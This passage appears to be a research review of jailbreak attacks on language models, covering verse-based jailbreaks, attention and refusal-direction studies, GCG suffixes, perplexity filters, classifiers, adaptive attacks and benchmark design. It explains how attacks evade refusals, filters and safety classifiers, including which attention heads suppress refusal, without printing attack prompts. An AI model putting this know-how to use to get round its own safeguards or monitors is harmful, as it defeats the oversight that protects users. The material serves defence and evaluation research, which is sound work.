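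The judging rule in the poetry study is another reason for doubt. It counted "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the reply contained no usable information. The same rule applied to prose and verse, but it may have inflated the unsafe rate more for verse. A model may answer a poem by discussing its images at length, which a judge could read as engagement, while a blunt prose request is more likely to get either help or a refusal. Bisconti and colleagues do give one such bland interpretation as an example of a safe reply, so the judges had some guidance. The folktale study doesn't include engagement in its list of criteria. Rescoring the 60,000 replies under Xie and colleagues' stricter rule would show how much of the 35-point rise came from replies that gave real help.

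DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reported that it was not entirely clear, even to the people who ran the study, why the poems worked. Testing a third version of each request would do more to answer this than testing more models. DeepSeek-R1 could also write a prose paraphrase as long as the poem and with the same metaphors. The difference in results between the plain request and the paraphrase would then measure the combined effect of length, vocabulary and drift, and the difference between the paraphrase and the poem would measure the effect of verse.

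### Developers' responses

Before publishing the poetry study, the researchers contacted every company whose models they had tested. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings. Google DeepMind told the press that it updates its safety filters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Meta had no immediate comment for MLex.

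In May 2026, a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), reported that Italian researchers had tricked 31 AI systems with poetic language. That figure seems to merge two studies, since the poetry experiments covered 25 models and the 31-model benchmark contains no poems. Responding to the reported attacks, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude's protections have many layers: "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others."

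The poetry study can't test that reply, because Bisconti and colleagues queried the models through their standard interfaces and didn't examine separate filters or account monitoring. The past-tense study offers a little evidence. OpenAI had placed a filter in front of its o1 models that blocked 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The rewording that weakened the model's refusals also got more requests past the filter, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion hadn't designed it to do so.

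## Ablations and internal measurements: why a change of style matters

The paired experiments don't show whether models answer poems because of the verse, the softer vocabulary or the extra length. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out by removing elements of the poems and recording the model's internal activity. They used Qwen3-14B, the largest open model their computing budget allowed, which had complied with more than four times as many requests in verse as in prose.

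### Removing and adding poetic devices

An ablation removes one part of something to see whether the rest still works. Sorokoletova and colleagues listed poetic devices, including alliteration, word choice, inverted syntax, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery. They tested each device on 30 pairs of prompts, removing it from poems that had worked as attacks and adding it to prose that the model had refused. They counted a device as a cause only if these edits consistently changed the outcome.

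On average, editing a stylistic device reversed the outcome about 16% of the time. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful attacks into refusals, and adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34% for removing rhyme and from 12% to 41% for adding it, which is too imprecise to rank the devices. Editing one device alone is also hard, since a new rhyme usually changes the rhythm, the syntax and some of the words.

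Word choice seems to have mattered most in the seven cases where adding rhyme got a request through. The researchers had replaced explicit terms with synonyms to make the prose rhyme, and they attribute the unsafe answers to those synonyms. They then tested vocabulary directly by putting the explicit terms from each prose request into its poem.

Suppose a cookery chatbot declines to answer "How do I repot a fern?" but answers a couplet about a green lodger who has outgrown her room. Swapping the words while keeping each form gives a couplet that mentions ferns and repotting, and a plain question about moving a green lodger to a bigger room. The chatbot's response depends on the words if it now declines the couplet and answers the plain question, and on the form if it still answers the couplet.

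In the real experiment, the swap changed the outcomes, but substituting moderately neutral words did not. This control shows that a change of wording isn't enough by itself. The result suggests that Qwen3-14B learned from refusal training to react to particular words, and that a poem avoids refusal when it lacks them, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. The result is also evidence against length as a full explanation, since a poem with a few words swapped is still long. But Sorokoletova and colleagues give no counts for either substitution, so the size of the effect is unknown.

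They conclude more broadly that poems work through accumulated stylistic irregularities together with the missing vocabulary, and that no single device is responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the swap, because word choice is one of the devices they list. Their main example is a poem that kept working after they removed several metrical devices and failed only once nearly all the poetic language was gone. By then the request was in plain words again, so vocabulary alone could explain the change. However, adding or removing purely figurative passages in the same poem made no difference, and neither did removing its technical terms.

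### A 72-number summary of attention

The second half of the study is about attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text as it writes. For each new token, every attention head (one of many parallel units in each layer) gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Bisconti and colleagues had predicted in the folktale study that literary attacks would produce different attention patterns from plain requests with the same intent.

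Qwen3-14B has 40 layers of 40 heads, so the first 50 tokens of a reply involve 80,000 sets of weights, and longer prompts have longer sets. To compare prompts, Sorokoletova and colleagues reduced all this to 72 numbers. They divided the 50 tokens into three phases $p$ (early, middle and late) and the layers into four groups $c$ that behave alike. They also sorted the prompt's tokens into six kinds $g$: figurative language, the harmful request itself, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the", and punctuation. If $A_i^{(t,\ell,h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to prompt token $i$ while the model writes token $t$, each number is

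$$f_{p,c,g} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in p,\; \ell \in c,\; i \in g} \; \max_h A_i^{(t,\ell,h)}.$$

If three heads give a comma weights of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, only the 0.40 enters the average.

They then trained linear probes, classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of these numbers, and tested them on prompts not used in training. For the probe that tells verse from prose, they always put both versions of a request in the same set, either training or test.

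| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy from always guessing the commoner label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5 | 50 |
| Safe or unsafe reply to prose | 67.3 | 50 |
| Safe or unsafe reply to verse | 65.8 | 53 |

More flexible classifiers did no better at predicting safety. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-14B recognises poetry well, and that this recognition is largely separate from what determines whether it refuses.

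The 98.5% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the summary could reveal a prompt's form regardless of what the model does with that form. Prose requests contain little figurative language, so that category alone is a strong clue. Length is also a clue, because attention weights add up to one and each token in a longer prompt, such as a poem, tends to receive less attention. Averaging within each category doesn't remove this effect. The strongest predictors are consistent with it, since high average attention to punctuation and function words pointed to prose. A probe trained on length alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from length, but the study doesn't include one.

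The weak prediction of safety is also hard to interpret. Keeping only the strongest of 40 heads and averaging over up to 33 layers could erase a signal that a few heads carry. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) similarly found that detectors could not robustly detect jailbreaks when they used a model's refusal signals only at the last token or only as an average over the text. The weights also come from when the model is already writing its reply, so some of the 66% may reflect a refusal under way rather than its cause.

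Researchers also disagree about whether attention explains behaviour. Sorokoletova and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace, who showed in 2019 that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, who replied that attention is still informative if the alternative weights have to be realistic. The poetry study doesn't intervene on attention, so it can show only a correlation.

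The explanation may also be specific to Qwen3-14B, because one attack can work on two models for different reasons. Verse raised compliance in 24 of the 25 models that Bisconti and colleagues tested, and Sorokoletova and colleagues take such transfer as a sign of a common mechanism. However, *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) found a difference between models when it compared the likely openings of replies to plain requests with those of replies to nine kinds of transformed request. On Gemma 4, 76% of the high-risk openings were not among the likely openings for the plain request. On Qwen 3.8, 57% were already likely for the plain request but became high-risk only in the context of the attack.

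### How suffixes crowd out the request

Missing trigger words can't explain why suffix attacks work, because a GCG prompt contains the harmful request in full. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced GCG's effect to the few formatting tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's message and the reply. They worked mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

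They first took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the attention that carries information from the suffix to these formatting tokens. Nearly all failed. For most suffixes, the block also stopped the majority of attacks when the researchers had already written the agreeable opening of the model's reply, so the suffix must do more than produce that opening. They then tried the reverse on 300 failed attacks, copying in the attention output at the formatting tokens from a successful attack on the same request, and most of them worked.

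To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, let $Y_i$ be the vector that attention passes from token $i$ to the last formatting token in a given layer, and let $Y$ be the sum of these vectors. The dominance of a stretch of text $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in T} Y_i,\; Y \right\rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

If the suffix contributes $(3, 0)$ and the request $(0, 1)$, the total is $(3, 1)$, so the suffix has a dominance of 0.9 and the request 0.1. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten instructions to comply. In some layers, they supplied almost all of the total.

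Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the later layers. The relationship also held among attacks that the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of success.

The evidence for this account is stronger than the evidence from the poetry probes because Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the attention and saw the behaviour change. They also tested a defence that needs no training. It finds the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the formatting tokens and cuts each to a tenth of its strength. On 1,500 GCG prompts, the ASR fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 points. The suffixes were fixed in advance, so an attacker who optimised new ones against the defence might do better.

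Nobody has reported trying this defence on poems. There is less reason to expect it to work on them, because a poem has no separate string competing with the request. If the vocabulary explanation is right, a poem omits the explicit words that a suffix has to keep from influencing the start of the reply.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Suffixes and poems could still cause the same failure deeper inside the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that open chat models represent refusal along one direction in their activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. This direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Removing it from the activations stops the model refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. If every jailbreak suppressed this direction, results for one attack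 would be good evidence about others. But the paper analyzes only one suffix on one model.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, pooled successful attacks from several methods, including GCG and PAIR, and identified about 20 attention heads in each of two Llama models that normally promote refusal but become less active under attack. Suppressing eight of these heads on plain harmful requests raised the ASR from about zero to 95% on Llama 3 8B and 82% on Llama 2. Suppressing about 20 random heads raised it only to 4% and 10%. Signals of harm in the middle layers stayed active even when the attacks succeeded.

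If a handful of attention heads can decide whether a model refuses, the 72-number summary could easily miss them. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that safety depends mainly on parts of the model other than attention, but the Llama result makes that less likely. Yin and colleagues don't claim that all attacks use these heads. Their main analysis pools the attack methods, so it can't show whether GCG and PAIR suppress the same ones. Of about 10,000 attacks, only 176 on Llama 3 and 378 on Llama 2 succeeded where the plain request failed.

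*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used finer measurements and found a similar overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into a small number of active features. The more a suffix token suppressed refusal, the less additional effect suppressing the model's harm-related features had, which suggests that the token and the feature suppression act partly through the same route.

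Alternatively, all these attacks may work because they are unfamiliar. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and picked out the 100 features most correlated with jailbreak success. On average, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these features and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Part of this gap comes from how they chose the features, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall. Training the model to bring these activations closer to those of failed attacks cut the ASR on new prompts from 46% to 7%.

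Suresh and colleagues also treated writing style as a form of unfamiliar input. In a small model trained only on children's stories, their method distinguished those stories from Shakespeare and modern poetry. But the model had no refusal training, so the test can't show a link between an unfamiliar style and a failure to refuse.

### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from a model's activations which prompts would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on attack methods included in training. On a method left out of training, they often did worse than chance, although they transferred better on a Mistral model. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. The probes may instead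 have learned to recognise the attack methods. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe can predict success fairly well by identifying the method, but this doesn't help with a method that wasn't in its training data.

More direct evidence comes from separating the harm and refusal signals, which the single refusal direction had combined. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that strengthening the harm direction made a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction made it refuse without changing its judgement of harm. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals under three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. A role-play prompt lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. PAIR's rewritten requests lowered the harm signal, and CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code, lowered both. For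 role-play and PAIR, both signals came back strongly while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to stop it.

The PAIR result is odd because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. It also contradicts the paper's summary, which says that successful attacks suppress refusal. A single direction may be too crude a measure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the kind of refusal a direction produces depends on the prompts used to calculate it. Rewriting those prompts to invite the model to refuse by saying it was unable to help, without changing the topic, raised the number of such refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50.

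Poems that replace explicit words with metaphors would most plausibly resemble PAIR's rewritten requests and lower the harm signal. This is a guess, because Chua and colleagues tested neither poems nor GCG. They did test whether training a model to resist some attacks protects it from others. The table gives ASRs in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, and after HARC, which uses the same data but trains the harm and refusal signals to rise together.

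| Model | PAIR | PAP | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 65.5 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned on refusals | 4.7 | 3.7 | 45.5 |
| HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 |

A tester who used only PAIR and PAP would conclude that ordinary fine-tuning had made the model nearly immune, even though CodeAttack worked more often than before. Fine-tuning had the same effect on Qwen2.5 7B, cutting PAIR's ASR from 75% to 16% but raising CodeAttack's from 42% to 51%. Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's weak effect on CodeAttack to the lack of a harm signal for the training to strengthen.

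Suffixes and poems may differ just as much. A tester could check by training a model to refuse one type of attack and measuring the other's success rate (ASR) before and after. Without that experiment, a low ASR for GCG is poor evidence that a model will refuse the same requests in verse.

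## Stealth and the testing of defences

Most of the experiments so far tested a model on its own. Developers often add other checks to a deployed model, such as filters that screen prompts before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user. A tester has to measure an attack's stealth separately for each check.

### What each observer can detect

A perplexity filter measures only how predictable a text is, so it treats a fluent request for help with a crime much like a harmless question. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. It can flag a fluent request because of its subject, but it may miss a disguise that its examples didn't cover. A human reader may recognise harmful intent even in an unfamiliar style.

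To avoid a refusal, the attacker must also disguise the request from the target model, but not so heavily that the model can't interpret it. The Base64 requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't decode avoided refusal but produced no useful answer.

A fluent attack can still be obvious in intent. COLD-Attack's suffixes read smoothly, but in the continuation setting the harmful request appears word for word before them.

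People also detect some attacks far more easily than others. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 16 people who knew the possible attacks looked for texts altered to win higher marks from an AI judge. They flagged at least 95% of the texts with inserted stock phrases, but only 49% of those made wordier. They flagged 14% of the texts altered by the study's own attack, hardly more than the 12% of unaltered texts they flagged. None of these attacks was a jailbreak, so detection rates for jailbreaks may differ.

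A stealthy attack also has to work. Let $F_i$ equal 1 if the observer flags attack $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that flagged prompts get no answer. The success rate against the defended system is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{defended}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)\,(1 - F_i).$$

The share of attacks that both jailbreak the unprotected model and go unflagged can't be calculated from the two separate rates. If 80% of attacks jailbreak the model and 50% go unflagged, anywhere from 30% to 50% do both.

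### The threshold of a perplexity filter

A perplexity filter flags every prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold $T$. Testers usually set $T$ with harmless prompts, by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and finding the threshold for which

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{PPL}(x) > T \mid x \text{ harmless}\big) = \alpha.$$

Published perplexity thresholds vary widely. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) allowed 10% false alarms on 5,000 harmless chatbot requests, which gave thresholds from 245 to 536, depending on the model that computed the perplexity. *AutoDAN* (2023), the paper that introduced AutoDAN-Zhu, allowed the same rate on more than 20,000 user prompts and got a threshold of 884. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) allowed only 0.1%, which gave a threshold of 15,900 for whole prompts scored by Llama 2. In the COLD-Attack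 experiments, GCG's prompts against Llama 2 had an average perplexity of 5,740, well below the 15,900 threshold, although a model other than Llama 2 computed that average.

False alarms matter because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its filter flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts. It then flags 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so about 91% of the prompts it flags are harmless. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity, so false alarms from a perplexity filter would also affect some users more than others.

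Jain and colleagues found that their filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, averaged over five models. A second version, which checks the prompt ten tokens at a time, flagged about 9%. They called these rates untenable for a filter that discards the prompts it flags, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

Checking perplexity over short stretches of text, one at a time, prevents a long fluent passage from hiding a short odd one. If 90 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and another 10 have a perplexity of 100,000, the perplexity of all 100 is only about 47.

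The following invented distributions show what a filter can and can't catch. Each column gives the percentage of prompts in each range of perplexity.

| Perplexity | Ordinary prompts | Gibberish suffixes | Fluent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 50 to 200 | 50 | 0 | 33 |
| 200 to 500 | 22 | 1 | 5 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Over 1,000 | 1 | 96 | 1 |

A threshold of 1,000 catches 96% of the gibberish suffixes and 1% of the fluent attacks, but also flags 1% of ordinary prompts. Lowering it to 200 catches all the gibberish but only 7% of the fluent attacks, and flags 30% of ordinary prompts. At 50, it catches 40% of the fluent attacks but flags 80% of ordinary prompts. No threshold works against the fluent attacks, because they are more predictable than most ordinary prompts.

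In *AutoDAN*, the attack suffixes had a perplexity of 12, while the median user prompt had a perplexity of 126. A perplexity filter had to reject more than 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack success rate (ASR) below 60%.

A perplexity filter's detection rate depends on the share of prompts above its threshold, not on their mean perplexity. Suppose two attacks both have a mean of 2,000. If every prompt from the first has a perplexity of exactly 2,000, a threshold of 1,000 catches them all. If nine in ten prompts from the second have a perplexity of 50 and the tenth has 19,550, the same threshold catches 10%. The averages in the COLD-Attack comparison therefore aren't enough to work out what share of GCG's prompts a filter would stop.

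Jain and colleagues also tried to get GCG past their filter by adding perplexity to its objective. This usually defeated the whole-prompt version of the filter but defeated the ten-token version only 20% of the time, and by then the attack worked about as rarely as a plain request. They concluded that evading the filter could be difficult with existing optimisers. *AutoDAN* appeared the following month and showed that the filter had looked strong mainly because the best-known optimiser was bad at writing fluent text.

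### Replaying known attacks

The simplest way to test a defence is to collect prompts that jailbreak an unprotected model and send them again with the defence in place. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, did this with four attacks on 100 harmful requests. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, a popular hand-written role-play prompt, and a hand-written template combined with a suffix found by random search.

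The evaluation covered five defences, including a perplexity filter. SmoothLLM sends the model several copies of the prompt with random character changes and takes a majority vote over the replies. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the prompt and uses a classifier, here Llama Guard, to check what remains. Synonym substitution replaces about one word in 20. The table gives success rates in per cent for the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna.

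| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 11 |
| PAIR | 69 | 69 | 55 | 0 | 22 |
| Role-play prompt | 90 | 90 | 73 | 1 | 17 |
| Template with random search | 89 | 88 | 68 | 24 | 2 |
| Average | 82 | 62.5 | 50 | 10.5 | 13 |

Of these four defences, the perplexity filter worked best against GCG but worst against the other three attacks, which it did nothing to stop. A developer who tested only with GCG would therefore choose it over Erase-and-Check, which did worst against GCG but had the best average. The fifth defence, which removes words missing from an English dictionary, also worked well only against GCG.

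These figures have two weaknesses. PAIR and the role-play prompt never succeeded against Llama 2 even without a defence, so its zeros in the defended tests don't show whether the defences work. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 71% to 17% with the perplexity filter, although the same filter had no effect on PAIR's prompts for Vicuna. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests. After Chao and colleagues released GCG's prompts, its success rate on the GPT models dropped to about 5%, and they suspect that the models had been patched. They also warn that replayed attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

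Guo and colleagues tested COLD-Attack's suffixes against several defences. They lowered a perplexity filter's threshold to between 20 and 60, and most of the prompts still passed at 60. If ordinary prompts resemble those in *AutoDAN*, a filter with that threshold would reject more than half of them, which would make it too strict to use in practice.

Attacks had the following success rates, in per cent, against the other defences under the keyword rule. RAIN makes a model evaluate its reply while writing it and go back if necessary.

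| Defence | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 86 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| RAIN | 94 | 88 | 80 | 56 |
| SmoothLLM | 76 | 60 | 56 | 66 |
| Llama Guard | 42 | 38 | 32 | 40 |

Llama Guard stopped more than half of the successful attacks on every model, although the attacks are fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. Guo and colleagues then compared four attacks against Llama Guard. The table shows the percentage of each that got past it, along with each attack's average perplexity.

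| Attack | Vicuna: perplexity | Vicuna: past Llama Guard | Llama 2: perplexity | Llama 2: past Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 822 | 20 | 5,740 | 34 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 33 | 30 | 152 | 62 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 15 | 2 | 102 | 58 |
| COLD-Attack | 33 | 42 | 25 | 40 |

On Vicuna, the most fluent attack was by far the easiest for Llama Guard to catch. On Llama 2, the two AutoDAN methods were best at evading it, with perplexities between those of COLD-Attack and GCG. GCG's gibberish, the least natural text, did worst there, which counts against Guo and colleagues' suggestion that less natural sentences may get past Llama Guard more easily. Neither model's results support using perplexity to predict what a classifier will catch.

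The paper doesn't make clear whether Llama Guard checked the prompts or the models' replies. It describes filtering replies in one place and prompts that bypass the filter in another. On Mistral, GPT-4 judged 42% of the replies to GCG's attacks harmful, but only 20% of the attacks got past Llama Guard, so it must have blocked many attacks whose replies GPT-4 considered acceptable. This is easier to explain if Llama Guard checked the prompts. If it checked only the replies, the results don't measure the stealth of the prompts.

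In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, with 100 fluent jailbreaks collected mostly from public sources. Their perplexity filter detected none of the jailbreaks at any of five thresholds. Erase-and-Check barely lowered the average attack success rate, from 13.3% without a defence to 13.2%. It has a mathematical guarantee that adding a suffix up to a set length can't reduce its detection rate below the classifier's rate on the plain requests. The guarantee depends on the position of the attack text, so it doesn't apply to a prompt with no suffix to delete.

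Pratap and colleagues also argue that defences can make models less safe, because SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Their results with a perplexity filter cast doubt on this. The filter flagged nothing, so it can't have affected the success rate, yet Phi-4's rate was 11% with the filter and 24% without it. That 13-point gap probably came from variation between runs, which could also explain the 14-point rise with SmoothLLM.

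### Attacks adapted to the defence

All these tests used attacks that were not adapted to the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences and adapted their attacks to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Against two defences that rely on careful prompting, the attack success rate was as low as 1% for a benchmark's static attacks and above 95% for attacks adapted to them. Against a defence that trains the model on attacks, the rate was 2% for static attacks and 96% for adapted ones. Three of four filter models let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Most of the 12 defences target prompt injection, but the two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better, as adapted attacks succeeded on 98%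 and 100% of HarmBench requests.

In the filter tests, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score as well as its decision, but outsiders often can't see the score. Even so, many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

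They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69% of them. The comparison favours people, since a scenario counted as broken if any one participant succeeded, but a tester who relied on the search alone would have missed weaknesses in nearly a third of the scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken rather than how much work that takes. A defence that increases the effort needed from a minute to a week would fail their test but could still deter many people. Their success rates also come from different benchmarks, so readers can't use them to rank the defences.

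### Classifiers and wrongful refusals

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers designed to guard the company's own models against universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many requests. The classifiers are trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

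Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), needs much less compute because a light first check passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, where it would have refused 0.05% of queries and increased compute by 3.5%. Its testers found no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight of their target questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. This result doesn't rule out attacks that get answers to only some of the questions, or less detailed answers to all of them.

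Later work at Anthropic found a more serious weakness. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest known jailbreak against deployed classifiers evades them almost completely and barely reduces the quality of the model's answers.

Wrongful-refusal rates depend on both the classifier and the harmless prompts used to test it. *SelfGuard* (2026), a detector for prompts that combine images and text, wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless prompts whose image and text didn't match, but 18% of harmless prompts with sensitive wording. Competing detectors flagged 45% to 82% of the sensitively worded prompts.

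*MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, reports false-alarm rates of 16% for a classifier built on Claude Sonnet and 45% for one built on GPT-4.1-mini. Both rates were measured on 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of prompts that resemble harmful ones. The study concludes that the second classifier would wrongly flag nearly half of clearly safe patient queries, but ordinary patients would probably trigger far fewer false alarms. Because of the choice of prompts, the 45% also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%.

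A good average score can also be misleading for a classifier. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector may score attacks higher than harmless text on average but still miss many of them at the strict threshold needed for a low false-alarm rate. A developer needs to know the detection rate at the threshold the system will use.

### Choosing and reporting the attacks

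Static attack sets cost little to run, and two laboratories that use the same prompts can compare their results. They also work well as a minimum requirement. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, sets a standard that requires developers to mitigate a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks, and several frontier models don't yet meet it. A model that fails such a test has a problem that anyone can exploit, but one that passes may only have learned to refuse those prompts, especially if they are public.

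An adaptive test imitates a determined attacker more closely, but its result depends on the tester's skill, time and budget. A low success rate could mean a strong defence or too little effort by the tester, and two teams that each write their own attacks can't easily compare their findings. Automation makes the effort easier to repeat. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacker model found failures within days without human experts. Nasr and colleagues argue that failing to break a defence, even in a thorough test, doesn't prove it robust.

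Developers can use a static set of attacks to check whether an update has weakened a defence. To support a claim that the defence will withstand people trying to defeat it, they need adaptive tests, preferably with human attackers as well.

Even without a filter, the naturalness of the attack prompts can change a comparison between models. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, estimated how often randomly drawn prompts make a model write an excessively long answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's risk appeared to be about one-fortieth of GPT-5.4's with unnatural prompts, but the two were within a factor of 1.6 with natural ones. Although an excessively long answer is not a jailbreak, a safety evaluation that samples gibberish could distort comparisons in the same way.

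A report on a defence should name the attacks used, the model they were written for, and whether the tester adapted them to the defence. For adaptive attacks, it should also state what the attacker knew and how many queries, how much computing and how many hours of human work they took. It should give the success rate with and without the defence, as scored by the same judge, along with the defence's threshold, its false-alarm rate and the source of the harmless prompts used to measure that rate. It should also list success rates separately for each attack, so that developers who expect different attackers can weight them differently.

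## Benchmarks that cross many attacks with many models

Two testers who agree on every attack success rate can still disagree about which model is safer. The table shows hypothetical attack success rates, in percent, for two models under three attacks.

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 40 | 14.7 | 40 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 10 | 13.3 | 15 |

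A tester who runs only attacks 1 and 2 finds A much safer. With attack 3 added, B looks slightly safer on the mean and much safer on the worst case. If the tester then adds a near-copy of attack 1 with the same rates, A again has the lower mean, at 11.5% compared with 13.8% for B. A has the lower mean whenever attack 3 carries less than about 30% of the weight.

Neither statistic gives the share of requests that an attacker could get answered by trying all three attacks. That share lies between 40% and 44% for A and between 15% and 40% for B, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same requests. To narrow these ranges, a tester has to keep the results for each request.

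*aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests for commercial and open models, scores resistance to three kinds of jailbreak from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models.

| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 90.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.0 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 78.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 41.0 | 99.1 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.0 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 70.4 |

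Grok 4.1 narrowly beats GPT-5 on two of the three tests but loses by 37 points on PAIR, the attack that revises its prompts. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 3 look equally safe on average, but Claude leads by 21 points on PAIR and trails by 25 on Cipher. Of these two, a developer who expects persistent attackers would do better with Claude, and one who expects encoded requests would do better with Gemini.

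### Thirty published attacks on ten models

Benchmarks usually contain few attacks because somebody has to program each one. In Jailbreak Foundry, released in February 2026, Fang and colleagues used AI agents to do the programming. One agent plans an attack program from a published paper, another writes it, and a third checks it line by line against the plan. The process takes 28 minutes on average. Across 30 attacks, the programs' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The largest differences were 16 points below the published rate and 20 points above it.

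They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, always with AdvBench requests and with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a mean ASR of 78.8%, and every attack succeeded on it at least half the time. GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%, but six attacks never worked on it and one worked 94% of the time.

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest mean attack success rate, 9.13%, and resisted 15 of the attacks completely. However, an attack that makes the model reconstruct a scrambled request succeeded 82% of the time, and one framed as work on a report succeeded 51% of the time. Without these two attacks, the mean would have been 5.0%, so a benchmark published before they appeared would have made the model look almost twice as robust on average and missed its worst failure.

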